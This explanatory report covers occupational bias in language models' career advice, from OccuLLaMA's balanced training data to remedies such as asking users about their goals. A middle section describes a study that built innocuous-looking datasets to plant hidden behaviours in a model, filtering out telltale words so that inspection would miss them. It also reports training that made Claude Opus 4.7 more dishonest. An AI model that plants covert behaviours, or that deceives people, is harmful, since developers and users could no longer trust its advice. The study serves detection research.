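To build a more balanced collection, the researchers took 1,037 job titles and their duties from the recruitment site Workable. For each duty, ChatGPT suggested topics that matter to someone doing the job, wrote questions about them and answered them. It also wrote conversations in which an experienced worker helps a newcomer solve a problem at work. After filtering, the collection had 148,772 items on 1,013 occupations, and most of the 26 occupational categories each made up between 2% and 6% of the data. Using ChatGPT cost only about $300.

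The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on this collection and compared the result, OccuLLaMA, with three models that other teams had built from LLaMA using different data. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and a model won only if GPT-4 chose its answer both times. On 250 real questions from the website Quora, OccuLLaMA beat WizardLM, one of the three, 86.4% of the time. Three people also rated the helpfulness of answers to 100 questions from 1 to 5. OccuLLaMA averaged 4.45, compared with 3.79 to 4.19 for the other three models and 4.57 for ChatGPT.

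Wider coverage probably explains some of the improvement. OccuLLaMA's lead over Vicuna, a rival model, was smaller in engineering and IT, which Vicuna's training data covered well. But OccuLLaMA also won easily on questions about real estate, which the researchers had kept out of its training data. So its training must have improved it more generally, perhaps because it included so many workplace questions with answers by ChatGPT. Training a second model on a skewed dataset of the same size, made in the same way, would show how much the balance contributed.

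The study's questions are the kind that people already in a job might ask, such as how to fix a weld that hasn't fused properly. It didn't test career advice. Xue and colleagues use "occupational bias" to mean that the data covers some occupations much more than others, which is different from prestige bias. A model could diagnose the bad weld correctly and still tell an 18-year-old to go to university instead of learning to weld. If ChatGPT had such a preference in 2023, its answers could even have passed it on.

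Balancing the data across categories also doesn't balance trades against office work. Construction, facilities and production are only three of the 26 categories, and the examples given for construction include "solution architect", which is usually a software job. Still, a model trained on thousands of questions about manual work could probably give a school-leaver a better picture of that work.

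### Creating a preference for academic careers

A developer who balanced the occupations in the training data might still be surprised by the model's advice, because examples about one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such effects on purpose, looking for datasets that read like ordinary training data but gave a model one of eight target behaviours. One target was a preference for academia, where the model recommends a professorship, a doctorate or university research as the best path, often over a job in industry.

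The preference therefore didn't arise by accident. The researchers used four methods to create it:

- An automated search wrote descriptions of possible collections, kept those that worked best and made small changes to them, over 40 rounds.
- A model learned to rewrite ordinary examples, with a reward for rewrites that would make answers favouring academia more probable.
- A "teacher" model, instructed to prefer academia, answered general questions, and filters removed any answer that hinted at the preference.
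- The researchers picked out existing examples that became more probable when the teacher had that instruction.

They also drew up a list of words to keep out of the data, including "professor", "research" and "PhD".

Each collection had about 150 examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on one of them and then asked it 81 questions. Most were plain requests for career advice, such as what a brilliant new graduate should do. Others described a specific dilemma, such as choosing between a faculty post and a better-paid job at a company. Another model scored each answer 1 for a firm recommendation of academia, 0.5 for a qualified one, 0.2 for a slight leaning towards it and 0 for none.

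Before this training, the model's average score was below 0.06. With collections from the automated search, the average was between 0.16 and 0.22, a range that Ye and colleagues report for five of the eight behaviours together. For academia alone, the rewriting method peaked at 0.163 and fell to 0.077 as the search continued. An average of 0.2 could come from 20 firm recommendations in every 100 answers, or from 40 qualified ones. The effect was real but modest, and most answers still didn't firmly recommend academia. (A different model did the scoring before and after training, but the two scorers agreed closely.)

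Almost all of the alternatives in these questions also require a degree, so the experiment doesn't test for bias against the trades. Before training, the model rarely recommended becoming a professor, even though professors ranked near the top of the status order that Kmetty and colleagues found in web text. This is weak evidence against the idea that models simply suggest the highest-status occupations. But this model is tiny by current standards, and the scores don't show which other jobs it preferred.

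Side effects like these also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest. In their own follow-up work, training on ordinary data alone raised some of the target behaviours above their starting level. A preference for degrees could plausibly arise in the same way, though nobody looked for one in this work.

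Reading the data is a poor defence. When 21 machine-learning researchers examined samples of these collections, in 63% of trials they named a behaviour that the data caused, and guessing would have been right in 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. Across all eight behaviours, 72% of the collections also worked on all five other models tested. But in a follow-up sample of 540 collections, only 66% passed a strict test for the target behaviour when the training was repeated.

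As with preference training, it is therefore safer to measure the advice before and after each round of training than to search the data for disparaging remarks about trades such as plumbing. The 81 questions are public and would be easy to adapt by replacing professorships with apprenticeships and gifted graduates with school-leavers.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In experiments, OccuQuest's balanced data improved answers for people at work, but the results don't show that the same data would change what a model recommends to an 18-year-old. For that, developers would need examples of advice based on each student's circumstances, with an apprenticeship recommended to one student and a degree to another. Splitting the examples evenly between the two would be a mistake, because there's no reason to think that half of all students are better suited to each. Even with suitable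 examples, developers would have to check the finished model because of the side effects described above.

Asking about goals before recommending anything is easier to introduce, and it fits OpenAI's aim of understanding what users want. The evidence for it is indirect and mixed. More detail about the student narrowed the class gap in the counselling audit, but that detail covered grades and attendance rather than goals. Naming the most relevant values improved the advice in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, while general personal details hardly helped GPT-5.4 predict which life someone would choose. So the model probably has to ask about the decision itself, such as whether the student likes working with their hands or needs a wage soon.

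Some people will want an answer straight away, and many 18-year-olds don't know what their goals are, so a model could give a short comparison first and ask two questions at the end. It should also be careful with users who have already stated a goal. If it asks a would-be plumber "Are you sure?" but helps a would-be lawyer with an application without asking the same question, it is steering users toward the more prestigious job.

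Having models look up current labour statistics would be the most direct way to correct their false beliefs. The models that overestimated AI salaries had no web search, and a model that has the official figure doesn't need to estimate typical pay. It's less certain that better figures would improve recommendations. The closest evidence is from an experiment on people, in which Bohren and colleagues found that accurate figures closed only half of the gap between pay offers to Indians and to Americans.

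The model also has to look up the right figures. The 12.5% return on a degree, for example, is the wrong comparison for a student who plans to learn a trade. The national median pay for plumbers can also mislead if plumbers earn far more or less where the student lives.

Of the three, looking up figures is probably the best to start with, along with asking a question or two about goals. Neither requires retraining the model, and a developer could compare the advice with and without them in a few days, using the title swap and the other tests described earlier. Changing the training data takes longer and has less predictable effects, so it makes more sense once those tests have shown that a preference remains when the figures are right.
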